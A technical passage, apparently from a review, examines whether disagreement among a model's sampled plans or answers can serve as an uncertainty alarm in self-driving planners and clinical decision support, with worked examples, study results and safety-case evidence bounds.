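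The model also samples the words of its explanation, which adds a second source of randomness. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared paths that each had their own explanation with paths that all shared one. Sharing barely reduced the variety of the paths, so most of the spread seems to come from the starting noise. The software generates a single path by default, so there is no spread to measure unless a developer requests more.

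Other systems sample the language itself. *LUNA-AD* (2026) has a language model choose a driving action several times and takes a vote. Computing the semantic entropy of Alpamayo's explanations could measure the wrong thing, because the explanations may not match how the model drives. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models ended up on the left or right when their output described a move to that side. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as chance. Another model, AutoVLA, did so in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset and 187 of 202 on a different one.

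The test may overcount Alpamayo's mismatches, since it would count a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right as one. But Manalu and colleagues also rewrote the model's explanation to describe a different manoeuvre. This moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, whereas blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. Ten explanations could therefore split evenly between left and right even if the ten paths were nearly identical.

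### A junction and an unfamiliar obstacle

Suppose a vehicle reaches a T-junction without a route instruction, so it may turn either way. Half of its plans end an average of 3 metres to the left and half an average of 3 metres to the right, with each plan within about 0.2 metres of its group's average. Later it comes across an overturned trailer, unlike anything in its training data, and its plans end anywhere between 5.2 metres left and 5.2 metres right.

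| | Junction | Overturned trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of all plans (m²) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Average of all plans | Straight ahead | Straight ahead |
| Variance within the left or right half (m²) | 0.04 | 2.3 |

A threshold on the variance would treat the two scenes alike. Averaging the plans would be dangerous in both, because at the junction the average path leads straight off the road. *MeanFuser* (2026) reports that averaging the candidate paths lowered its planner's score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, by 17.8 points to 71.2.

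The last row of the table suggests that we could separate the scenes by grouping the plans and then measuring the spread within the largest group. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots. It groups sampled movements by the positions they lead to, so that small errors at each step can add up before the comparison.

Grouping doesn't distinguish the trailer from the junction if both produce two tight groups. Suppose the developer has two separately trained planners. At the junction, each sends half its plans left and half right. At the trailer, one planner always goes left and the other always goes right. The pooled plans have an entropy of 1 bit in both scenes, but it comes entirely from variation within each planner at the junction and entirely from the difference between the planners at the trailer. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) calculates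 this split for forecasts of other road users' movements. It estimates the entropies from samples because the predicted distributions are too complicated for an exact formula.

The developer can run two further checks with only one planner. The first is to supply the route, which should remove a split caused by the missing instruction but leave the plans around the trailer scattered. The second is to measure how far the scene is from the training data, as the kernel-variance heads do for robots. Neither check is conclusive, since an unfamiliar scene may be easy to drive through, and there may be a cyclist hidden from view at a familiar junction.

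All of these measurements require the plans to differ. *MeanFuser* counted 84 test scenes in which all 20 candidates from the original DiffusionDrive left the drivable area. In some of those scenes, the candidates may have been quite similar.

### Two scores designed for flow matching

Two methods apply these ideas to flow-matching models, but their developers tested them on robot arms, not on vehicles.

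Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, developed velocity-field disagreement (VFD), the two-policy score that Keller and colleagues compared with distance from the training data. The software starts from random noise and follows the directions of the first policy. At every step, it also calculates the direction in which the second policy would move from the same point. For two exact flow-matching models, the difference between their output distributions is

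D = ∫ s/(1 − s) × E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement late in the process counts for more. If both policies have learned the same even split between left and right, their directions match at every point and D is 0, however widely the plans differ.

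Römer and colleagues set alarm thresholds using 10 or 20 successful attempts per task. VFD's balanced accuracy for detecting failures averaged 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative and 0.61 for the entropy of sampled movements. VFD raised false alarms in 19% of successful attempts, while two detectors of unfamiliar observations did so in 42% and 46%. Those detectors responded to unfamiliar objects in the background, which the robot could often cope with.

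Training such models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model twice, using the same data in a different order each time. The two policies therefore share any mistakes from pretraining, which VFD cannot detect.

Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, use a single model and try to ignore variety among valid strategies. They apply the law of total variance, with the partly formed action z in the place of the model M:

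Var(a) = E[Var(a | z)] + Var(E[a | z])

At the junction, z already leans left or right after enough steps. The second term then contains the difference between the two turns, and the first contains the uncertainty that remains about the chosen turn. The method keeps only the first term and estimates it for the action under way. In one dimension the estimate is

Var(a | z) = (1 − τ)²/τ × [1 + (1 − τ)v′]

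where τ is how far the process has advanced, from 0 to 1, and v′ is how fast the network's predicted direction changes with z. The software can calculate this from one generated plan, without sampling others.

The result depends on τ, which the developer chooses. If the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, exact models would give the following average scores for the two scenes above.

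| τ | Junction (m²) | Overturned trailer (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Early on, z contains almost no information about the turn, so the score includes the split and is similar for both scenes. Halfway through, the trailer scores about ten times as high as the junction. Near the end, z nearly determines the plan in both scenes, and the scores are close again. Ben-Ami and colleagues used 0.9, where their score agreed best with the entropy of sampled actions (a correlation of 0.88), but in their tests, moving the objects raised the score more clearly at 0.5.

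They used the score to decide how many actions a simulated arm should carry out before planning again. In a task with two coffee pots, where the arm could start with either pot, the entropy of sampled plans was much higher than in other tasks, while the new score changed little. Both methods succeeded in 75% of attempts, but the new one planned 15% less often. This supports the claim that the new score is less sensitive to valid alternatives. But the score comes from one set of weights, so it does not measure missing knowledge, and it will be low if the model steers confidently towards the trailer.

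### Braking when the plans disagree

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested using the spread of a planner's sampled paths to control the brakes. Their system, EnDfuser, uses the perception network of an existing driving system, TransFuser++, to combine camera images with laser scans. A diffusion planner then turns 128 random starting points into 128 paths in two refining steps. Each path covers the next 2 seconds with eight points, 0.25 seconds apart. The "ensemble" in the title is 128 samples from one trained network, so all of the spread is within-model.

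The software converts each path into a speed by doubling the distance between two points that are half a second apart. It then calculates the variance of the 128 speeds. Normally the vehicle follows one randomly chosen path, but if the variance exceeds a threshold, the software sets the desired speed to 0 and the vehicle brakes. The best threshold was 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 metres per second, or 2.3 km/h.

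An even split between waiting and driving off at 4.6 km/h is enough to exceed this threshold. Both choices may be valid, in which case stopping is harmless because waiting was one of them. Stopping is more dangerous if the vehicle is already halfway across the junction.

Wintel and colleagues trained three networks and ran each one nine times on each of two sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

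| | LAV, no rule | LAV, threshold 0.4 | Longest6, no rule | Longest6, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 76.4 | 78.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Timeouts | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

On LAV, which uses towns that were not in the network's training data, the score rose by 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points, so the gain is only about 1.4 standard errors even if all 27 runs count as independent. On Longest6, which has denser traffic, the vehicle had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often, and the score fell slightly. A threshold of 0.3 made the vehicle brake more often, but the collision rate on Longest6 was 1.11, no better than without the rule.

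The rule might also work just because it slows the vehicle down. To check this, Wintel and colleagues lowered the speed by a fixed 0.5 or 1 km/h on LAV. The larger reduction gave a similar driving score but more timeouts, and they conclude that the rule tends to brake in dangerous places. That seems plausible, but the differences are so small that the evidence is weak.

They then examined the 100 moments with the highest variance in one run of Longest6. In 83 of them, the vehicle was interacting with other road users, for example at a junction or while changing lanes. They found no visible cause for the high variance in the other 17. Seven of the 100 scenes included a collision, and another nine included unsafe behaviour, such as cutting into traffic. An emergency stop might not have prevented anything in the remaining 84.

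Wintel and colleagues attribute part of the spread to the unpredictable behaviour of other road users, and more training would not remove this part. They attribute another part of the spread, found in the steering, to label noise, but its source is missing information about the route. The network receives only the next point on its route, so when its path extends beyond that point, it has to predict where the expert went without route information. A second route point would supply that information. This part of the spread does not affect the braking rule, which uses only speeds in the near future.

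They accept that variance alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and suggest counting the groups of plans or measuring their entropy. They also found dangerous situations that the system failed to anticipate, possibly because the training data covered them poorly. A measure of missing knowledge would be most useful in those cases.

The study reports that less than 0.001% of its roughly 700,000 frames had a variance above 0.4, which is at most seven frames. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because braking in seven frames could hardly change the average speed. The percentage may be a mistake.

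### Asking an expert, or stopping

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses the two kinds of uncertainty for different purposes. A vehicle in the CARLA simulator learns by trial and error to cross junctions without traffic lights. One shared network feeds several output heads, each trained on a different part of the vehicle's experience. Each head predicts a distribution of future rewards for every possible acceleration.

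The "epistemic" score is the disagreement between heads. The "aleatoric" score is the variance within the worst part of the predicted distribution for the chosen action, after averaging the heads. In training, the vehicle requests advice from a rule-based expert when either score is high compared with recent values. It follows the expert for five steps and then drives alone for at least five. This raised the success rate from 67.0% to 73.5% in moderately dense traffic and from 55.3% to 60.7% in the densest traffic. The baseline vehicle received no advice, so the advice may have helped regardless of its timing.

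The expert is not available after training, so Abouelazm and colleagues make the vehicle slow to a stop when the aleatoric score exceeds the 90th percentile of its values on validation drives. With their best method, success in moderately dense traffic rose from 73.5% to 76%, which is within the variation between runs. When training used another measure of disagreement, success was 71% with the stop, compared with 72.6% in one configuration without it.

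So the score that stops the vehicle here is not the disagreement between models. This is sensible at a junction, where the danger often comes from what other drivers might do. The label "aleatoric uncertainty" is debatable, though. Abouelazm and colleagues give a blocked view as an example, but a vehicle can creep forward to see round the obstruction, just as a chatbot can ask what a vague question means.

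### What the vehicle does with an alarm

The mildest response to disagreement is to slow down. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a vehicle that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, and at 20 metres per second it needs 33. Slowing down early also gives the sensors time to collect more information. A robot can also collect more information without changing speed. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), high disagreement makes a robot arm examine part of the camera image more closely. The software keeps the noise schedule and the number of steps fixed while it measures disagreement, so the scores stay comparable.

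Handing over to a person takes longer. If a driver needs five seconds to take control, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. EnDfuser plans only 2 seconds ahead, so it would have to alert the driver before its plans extended as far as the problem. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which leaves a margin of 1.4 seconds. In a vehicle without a driver, a remote operator would have to understand the scene before acting.

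A vehicle can also stop, but a sudden stop on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, and stopping in a junction blocks traffic. An alarm should therefore lead to a manoeuvre that suits the location, and the planner has to choose it even though the system may have misinterpreted the scene.

Calculating the score takes time as well. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres during every 0.1 seconds of delay. The table converts the delays in these studies into distances. These distances show only the order of magnitude, because the hardware differed and all rows but the first come from robot arms.

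| Calculation | Extra time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| EnDfuser with 128 paths, compared with TransFuser++ | 3.5 ms | 0.1 m |
| VFD, two policies, cheapest version | 32 ms | 1.0 m |
| VFD, two policies, full version | 89 ms | 2.7 m |
| Flow-field score of Ben-Ami and colleagues | 136 ms | 4.1 m |
| VFD, four policies | 251 ms | 7.5 m |
| Entropy of 20 sampled action sequences | 514 ms | 15.4 m |

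For the robot arm, the version of VFD that needs the least computation lowered the balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.70, while using four policies raised it to 0.78. Replacing the second policy with a noisy copy of the first gave a balanced accuracy of 0.68 and added 29 milliseconds.

Sampling takes longer when the model also generates explanations in language. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 milliseconds for one plan, including 70 for the explanation and 8.75 for the path. Generating nine more paths from the same explanation, one after another, would take 79 milliseconds, in which a car moving at about 30 metres per second travels 2.4 metres. Generating nine more explanations with their paths would take 709 milliseconds, or 21 metres of travel. Parallel computing reduces these times, but Jeon and colleagues still found that the time grew in proportion to the number of paths when each had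 its own explanation. A vehicle can start to follow a plan while the software calculates the disagreement score, so the delay may affect only the alarm.

False alarms are probably the greater obstacle. A planner that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour. If 0.1% of them trigger a false alarm, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily up to 36 times an hour. If a situation that requires a stop arises once in 100 hours, even an alarm that never misses one would sound falsely 3,600 times for each time it was needed. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but less so because consecutive images are nearly identical and tend to produce the same mistake.

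Some developers would rather have the network adapt than stop the vehicle. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that unfamiliar conditions severely degrade driving models, and proposes updating the model's weights on the road. The updates use the entropy of the network's perception outputs and a comparison of its earlier plans with the vehicle's later movement, which is evidence from outside the model's own samples. But if the updates lower the entropy, a disagreement score may also fall before the network has learned anything about the new conditions. A developer who combines this kind of adaptation with a disagreement alarm would therefore have to recalibrate the alarm as the weights change.

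## Using disagreement in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that suggests a diagnosis, a treatment or a level of urgency. A disagreement score mainly helps to pick out cases that a clinician should review before anyone acts on the suggestion. A hospital usually has minutes or hours for this review, compared with a fraction of a second in a vehicle, so delay matters less than choosing the right cases.

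A model's sampled answers can disagree, physicians can disagree, and the model can be wrong, and any of these can happen without the others. A model that answers "tonsillitis" in all ten samples is still wrong if the patient has a viral infection. If ten physicians split evenly on whether to operate on a frail patient, there may be no wrong answer. To catch errors, a hospital needs a score that is higher when the model is wrong, but to make sure patients hear about reasonable alternatives, it needs one that is higher when physicians disagree.

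### Cases that divide physicians

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, each with two medically reasonable options. Twelve language models answered each dilemma ten times at temperature 1, and 25 physicians answered each dilemma once.

The physicians' median entropy was 0.855 bits, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so each of them gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Repeated sampling from one of these models would therefore give almost no help in finding the cases that divide physicians.

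Rewording the cases would not help much either. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the sentences about the patient's values, three leading models changed their recommendations less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the meaning of those sentences raised the rate to 23%, so the models were not consistent simply because they ignored them.

However, the comparison with physicians is uneven. The physicians' entropy measures differences between people, while each model's entropy measures differences between repeated answers from the same model. A physician who answered the same case ten times might also give the same answer each time. It would be fairer to compare the panel with a group of different models. The 12 models' priorities, such as how much weight they gave to the patient's wishes, varied about as much as the physicians' did. Comparing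 models might therefore reveal some of the disagreement that sampling one model misses, although the models may not disagree on the same cases as the physicians.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies judgments of how urgently a patient needs care, which more often have a right answer. Its 914 cases use four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Five emergency physicians rated each case that did not already have a usable label. The researchers classed 697 cases as having a consensus and 217 as ambiguous.

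Twelve models classified each case five times at temperature 1. On the ambiguous cases, no model's answers closely matched the spread of the physicians' ratings, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated. Some of the mismatch may be due to chance, because five samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution over four levels. On the 527 consensus cases with a single agreed level, the models' most common answers were right between 53.3% and 85.3% of the time, depending on the model.

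The models also gave different advice when they wrote an ordinary reply instead of choosing a level. Claude Opus 4.7 chose too low a level in 7.1% of the clear cases, but a second model rated 25.6% of its written replies as conveying too little urgency. All 12 models shifted in this direction. A hospital that samples the multiple-choice answers would therefore measure disagreement in a different output from the one its patients read.

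### The same wrong diagnosis 500 times

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* gives an example of consistent error. The researchers hid about half of the symptoms in synthetic patient records and kept only cases in which the remaining symptoms fitted several diagnoses. They took two queries from these cases and repeated them 500 times.

One patient had acute viral pharyngitis, a viral throat infection. Several configurations wrongly answered "acute tonsillitis" all 500 times, so their entropy and accuracy were both 0. Drawing 500 identical answers instead of ten lowers the highest plausible rate of a different answer from 26% to 0.6%, but it did not reveal the error.

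These models lacked information about the patient, and sampling did not reveal that gap. A well-calibrated model would have spread its answers over the diagnoses that fitted the visible symptoms. When the researchers' software asked follow-up questions about symptoms and passed on the answers, the share of exactly correct diagnoses over 1,034 cases rose from at most 11.0% to at least 57.7%.

The same thing happened with questions about food. Llama 3.3 70B called both a safe food and an unsafe food unsafe on all 1,000 attempts, giving it an entropy of 0 and an accuracy of 50%. Mistral Large's answers split almost evenly on the safe food, with an entropy of 0.999 bits, so an entropy threshold would have caught its uncertainty. The paper warns that entropy measures consistency, not correctness. It also treats these repeated tests as exploratory because they cover only two queries per task.

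### How many errors a threshold can catch

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 cases, with ten samples per case, and gets 100 wrong. The samples are unanimous on half of the errors, and they disagree on 180 of the 900 correct answers. The 50 unanimous errors have a disagreement score of 0, the same as the unanimous correct answers. A disagreement threshold can therefore catch at most the other 50 errors, unless it refers every case.

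| Cases referred to a clinician | Number referred | Errors caught | Correct answers referred | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| At least 3 of 10 samples differ from the most common answer | 95 | 35 | 60 | 7.2% |
| Any sample differs | 230 | 50 | 180 | 6.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | None left |

Referring every case with any disagreement catches 50 errors, compared with the 23 expected from referring 230 cases at random. The score is therefore useful, but the clinician reviews 3.6 correct answers for every error. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the correct answers takes her 30 hours.

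She may also make mistakes. If she corrects 40 of the 50 errors but wrongly changes 5% of the 180 correct answers, she adds 9 new errors. The total then falls from 100 to 69 instead of to 50.

A more accurate model would make referral less efficient if the other proportions stayed the same. With 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the rule would catch 5 errors and refer 198 correct answers, or about 40 for each error caught. The hospital might still accept this workload if the errors were dangerous enough.

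Unanimous errors also limit the AUROC. They have the lowest possible score, so they can at best tie with correct answers. If a share u of the errors is unanimous, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − u/2

If half of the errors are unanimous, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.75, and in the example above it is 0.67. The formula can also be used to calculate, from a reported AUROC, an upper limit on the share of errors that were unanimous.

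In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties and measured the entropy of ten sampled answers, shuffling the options each time. On questions from the six more common specialties, the AUROC for detecting errors from entropy was 0.837 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.861 for s1.1-32B, two models that write out their reasoning. By the calculation above, at most 33% of DeepSeek-R1-70B's errors and 28% of s1.1-32B's were unanimous. The illustration above is more pessimistic than these results, but the limit could differ for real patients, whose histories are less tidy than exam questions.

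The expected calibration errors for these two models were 0.051 and 0.065. Another method took less computation because it needed only one answer per question. It measured the length of the model's reasoning and counted the questions and the uses of "Wait" in it. A regression trained on answers already marked right or wrong turned these measurements into a confidence score. The method's AUROCs were lower, at 0.793 and 0.769, but its scores were better calibrated, with errors of 0.014 and 0.039.

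The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had the highest overall AUROC for semantic entropy. It was also among the worst calibrated and answered only 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly. A hospital that chose a model by AUROC alone would get good warnings of wrong answers, but from a model that gets about half of those questions wrong.

Averages also hid differences between kinds of question. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained further on medical text, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, at 71.5%. But its entropy was the worst calibrated there and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. On speech-language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. A hospital therefore has to test the score on its own specialties.

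Testoni and Calixto also used 20 samples per question to build conformal sets of answers, aiming to include the correct answer 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets included it 93.8% of the time, with an average of 1.18 options per set. Llama-3.1-70B's sets averaged 1.08 options but included it only 85.5% of the time, and they missed the target in all six specialties tested. Testoni and Calixto attribute this shortfall to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions. Unanimous errors may have contributed, because a set built only from sampled answers can't include an option that the model never gave.

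### One added sentence about the patient

Calibration can also differ between groups of patients. In *Calibrated?* (2026), Testoni and Calixto added a sentence about sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 medical exam questions. They chose questions where this information was not meant to affect the answer. Nine models answered each version ten times, and the researchers defined confidence as 1 minus the normalised entropy.

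| Change after the added sentence, in percentage points | GPT-4.1-mini | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, "heterosexual" | −1.40 | −2.65 |
| Accuracy, "homosexual" | −3.05 | −7.21 |
| Confidence, "heterosexual" | +0.14 | −1.99 |
| Confidence, "homosexual" | −0.13 | −5.49 |

With the word "homosexual", GPT-4.1-mini gave about 72 more wrong answers over the whole set, while its average confidence stayed at about 91%. A system that refers patients when this confidence falls below a threshold would probably refer about as many as before and miss most of the added errors. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from adding any sentence, since "heterosexual" also lowered accuracy, but the difference between the two words was statistically significant.

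OpenBioLLM-70B became less consistent, so a threshold would refer more of these patients. But its confidence was still less reliable, with a Brier score 32% worse than on the original questions. GPT-5.1, the most accurate of the nine models, lost only 1.35 points on multiple-choice questions but 3.81 when it had to write its own answer. In one case, its confidence remained high even though it changed its explanation of kidney failure from liver disease, which was correct, to one involving HIV, which nothing in the case supported.

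Testoni and Calixto argue that removing such details from records is not a robust solution, because they can be medically relevant and a model may infer them from other text. A hospital can instead run a case with and without the added detail and compare the answers, as with paraphrases. If the detail should make no difference but the diagnosis changes, at least one of the diagnoses is wrong, even if each version gives ten identical samples. The hospital also has to check calibration separately for each group.

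### An "epistemic" trigger for review

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews a patient about eight aspects of a symptom, such as its location and severity. A language model then produces five lists of possible diagnoses at temperature 0.7. The software groups diagnoses with the same meaning and calculates semantic entropy, which the researchers call epistemic uncertainty. If the entropy exceeds 0.5, the software adds a warning for a reviewing agent.

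All five lists come from the same model weights, and they may differ because the model lacks medical knowledge or because the history fits several diseases. Labeling the differences "epistemic" is misleading because the software has not separated these two causes.

The formula causes another problem. The software pools every diagnosis from all five lists and calculates

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j / log₂ C

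where p_j is the share of diagnoses in group j and C is the number of groups. A doctor's list normally contains several possibilities, and the formula treats these as disagreement even when all five lists are identical.

| Contents of the five lists | Score | Triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack in all five | 0 | No |
| Heart attack in four, acid reflux in one | 0.72 | Yes |
| Heart attack, acid reflux and muscle strain in all five | 1.00 | Yes |
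| A different single diagnosis in each | 1.00 | Yes |

This may explain why the average score over 150 simulated cases was 0.928. Since no score can exceed 1, at least 129 of the 150 cases (86%) must have been above the threshold, and a trigger that selects so many cases does little to direct a reviewer's attention.

Srivastava and colleagues report that the full system reached 49.3% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for a baseline. However, they counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in the pooled lists. The full system had five lists and the baseline had one, so extra guesses could account for the gain. With the structured interview but only one list, the system reached 32.7%. They did not test whether the entropy was higher for wrong diagnoses, and they left the reviewing agent out of the evaluation.

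They did find that more complete interviews were associated with lower entropy, but the correlation was only −0.181, which explains about 3% of the variation. Even a strong correlation would mainly show that information about the patient narrows the list, not that the score detects gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

The trigger can catch a case in which the five samples favour different diagnoses, but not one in which all five give the same wrong diagnosis. It also adds little protection if the reviewing agent tends to make the same error as the model that made the diagnosis. The developers could improve the trigger by comparing only the leading diagnosis in each list, choosing the threshold from cases with known outcomes, and sending flagged cases to a clinician.

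### Scans and risk scores after a change of hospital

Software that reads scans more often uses dropout or an ensemble, as did the oxygen monitor and the eye-photograph grader described earlier. A threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another because a different scanner changes the spread. In the single layer analysed earlier, the standard deviation from dropout is proportional to the strength of the input signals. A scanner that produces images 20% brighter would increase every standard deviation by 20%, even though the network would have the same information about the patients.

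Suppose the scores at the first hospital are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold of 1.32 refers 10% of scans. If every score rises by 20%, the same threshold refers 34%, and if every score falls by 20%, it refers 0.5%. Most imaging software adjusts brightness before the scan reaches the network, which reduces this effect, but differences in contrast, resolution or noise can remain.

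The second hospital may notice the extra referrals in the first week. Too few referrals would be harder to notice, since a low referral rate could also mean that the network was performing well. The hospital therefore needs scans with confirmed diagnoses from its own machines before it can set a threshold or trust the old one.

Ensembles can fail in the same way if their members learn the same shortcut. Suppose the first hospital used a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients. Every network in the ensemble might learn to associate the look of those images with serious disease. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the networks could then agree on false alarms. Adding images from the second hospital to the training data could help, but adding more networks trained only at the first would not.

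Risk prediction needs a different kind of referral rule, because the software predicts a probability instead of a diagnosis. A patient with a 10% risk of a stroke will probably not have one, and that would not make the forecast wrong. The clinician often needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify treatment. The following example assumes that she treats patients whose risk is above 10%.

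| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk according to five models | 8%, 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% | 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Models above the treatment threshold | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With a threshold on the standard deviation, the second patient would be referred first, even though all five models' estimates favor treating that patient. Disagreement matters more for the first patient because it could change the decision. A referral rule can account for this by counting how many estimates fall on each side of the treatment threshold. This rule still can't detect a risk that all five models underestimate, for example because the disease is more common at the new hospital.

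### When a low score makes clinicians check less

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that nobody checks the cases below the threshold. In practice, a clinician may see every suggestion and its score, and may check less carefully when the score is low. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Showing clinicians the disagreement score could make their final decisions worse even if the score ranks cases well. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose that clinicians who see no score catch 60 of the 100 errors. With the score, they check the 230 flagged cases more carefully and catch 40 of the 50 errors there. If they relax on the other 770 cases, where the sampled outputs all agree, and catch only 10 of the 50 errors there, they catch 50 in total, ten fewer than without the score. They would have to catch at least 20 of the errors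 in the unflagged cases to do as well as they did without it.

The wording on the screen may affect how much clinicians relax. If software converts an entropy of 0 into "100% confidence", a clinician could reasonably take this to mean confidence that the diagnosis is right. "The model gave the same answer ten times" is more accurate and doesn't imply that the answer is right. A warning of "high epistemic uncertainty" could also mislead her if the samples differ because the patient's history is vague. Listing the competing diagnoses would be more useful, since she could then ask about the symptoms that distinguish them.

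A hospital can measure the effect of showing clinicians the disagreement score by randomly assigning which clinicians see it and comparing the two groups' final decisions on all cases. Comparing only flagged cases would miss the harm, because the extra errors occur in cases with low scores.

After introducing the score, the hospital also needs to keep sending some low-scoring cases for independent review. If it reviewed 77 of the 770 unflagged cases in the example, it would expect to find about 5 errors. Finding 5 would be compatible with a true error rate between about 2% and 15%, so the hospital would need several rounds of review to learn whether the rate was acceptable.

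## What a safety case can claim from a disagreement score

A hospital or vehicle maker that relies on a disagreement alarm eventually has to persuade others, such as regulators, that the system is safe enough. Engineers in rail, defence and nuclear power do this with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

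*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a safety case. The developer states a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The developer also records the assumptions and operating conditions on which the argument depends.

Suppose an automated shuttle drives a fixed route and has an alarm that stops it when its planner's sampled paths disagree. During the test, the alarm only records whether it would have stopped the shuttle, because an actual stop would prevent testers from learning whether the junction crossing would have failed. A crossing fails if the safety driver has to intervene.

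| Part | Entry for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Claim | The alarm flags at least 65% of failed crossings two seconds or more in advance, and sounds in at most 5% of successful ones, each with 95% confidence |
| Argument | The tested crossings are a random sample of those on the route, and nobody used them to tune the alarm |
| Evidence | The alarm flagged 210 of 300 independent failures and sounded in 30 of 1,000 successes |
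| Assumptions | Daylight, dry roads, speeds below 30 km/h and the recorded software configuration |

Nobody can test a developer's claim that "the system knows when it does not know", because it does not define a failure or specify any rates or operating conditions. Taken literally, the claim is also false for any model that repeats the same wrong answer, such as the models that diagnosed tonsillitis 500 times. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", reasons why an argument might fail. The safety case for any alarm based on disagreement should include unanimous errors among its defeaters.

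*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) also starts with the safety argument. It selects pieces of evidence in the argument for an automated parking system and ties the uncertainty estimates to them. Starting with the argument helps because a developer who starts with a score tends to look for a claim that suits it.

### How many failures the evidence needs

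If an alarm flags all of 300 independent failures, a safety case can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate, the share of failures it doesn't flag, is below about 1%. An alarm with miss rate m flags all n failures with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which is 4.9% when m is 1% and n is 300. In general, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after no misses in n failures is about 3/n.

| Independent failures tested | Failures missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
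|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 5 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 90 | 35% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row is about the size of Lee and Har's test of noise scales on a real robot arm, which included ten failures. Even an alarm that caught all ten could have a miss rate as high as 26%. The shuttle's result is in the row with 90 misses, and that row's bound is why the claim is 65% although the alarm flagged 70%. The same calculation for 30 false alarms in 1,000 successes gives an upper bound of 4.0%. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

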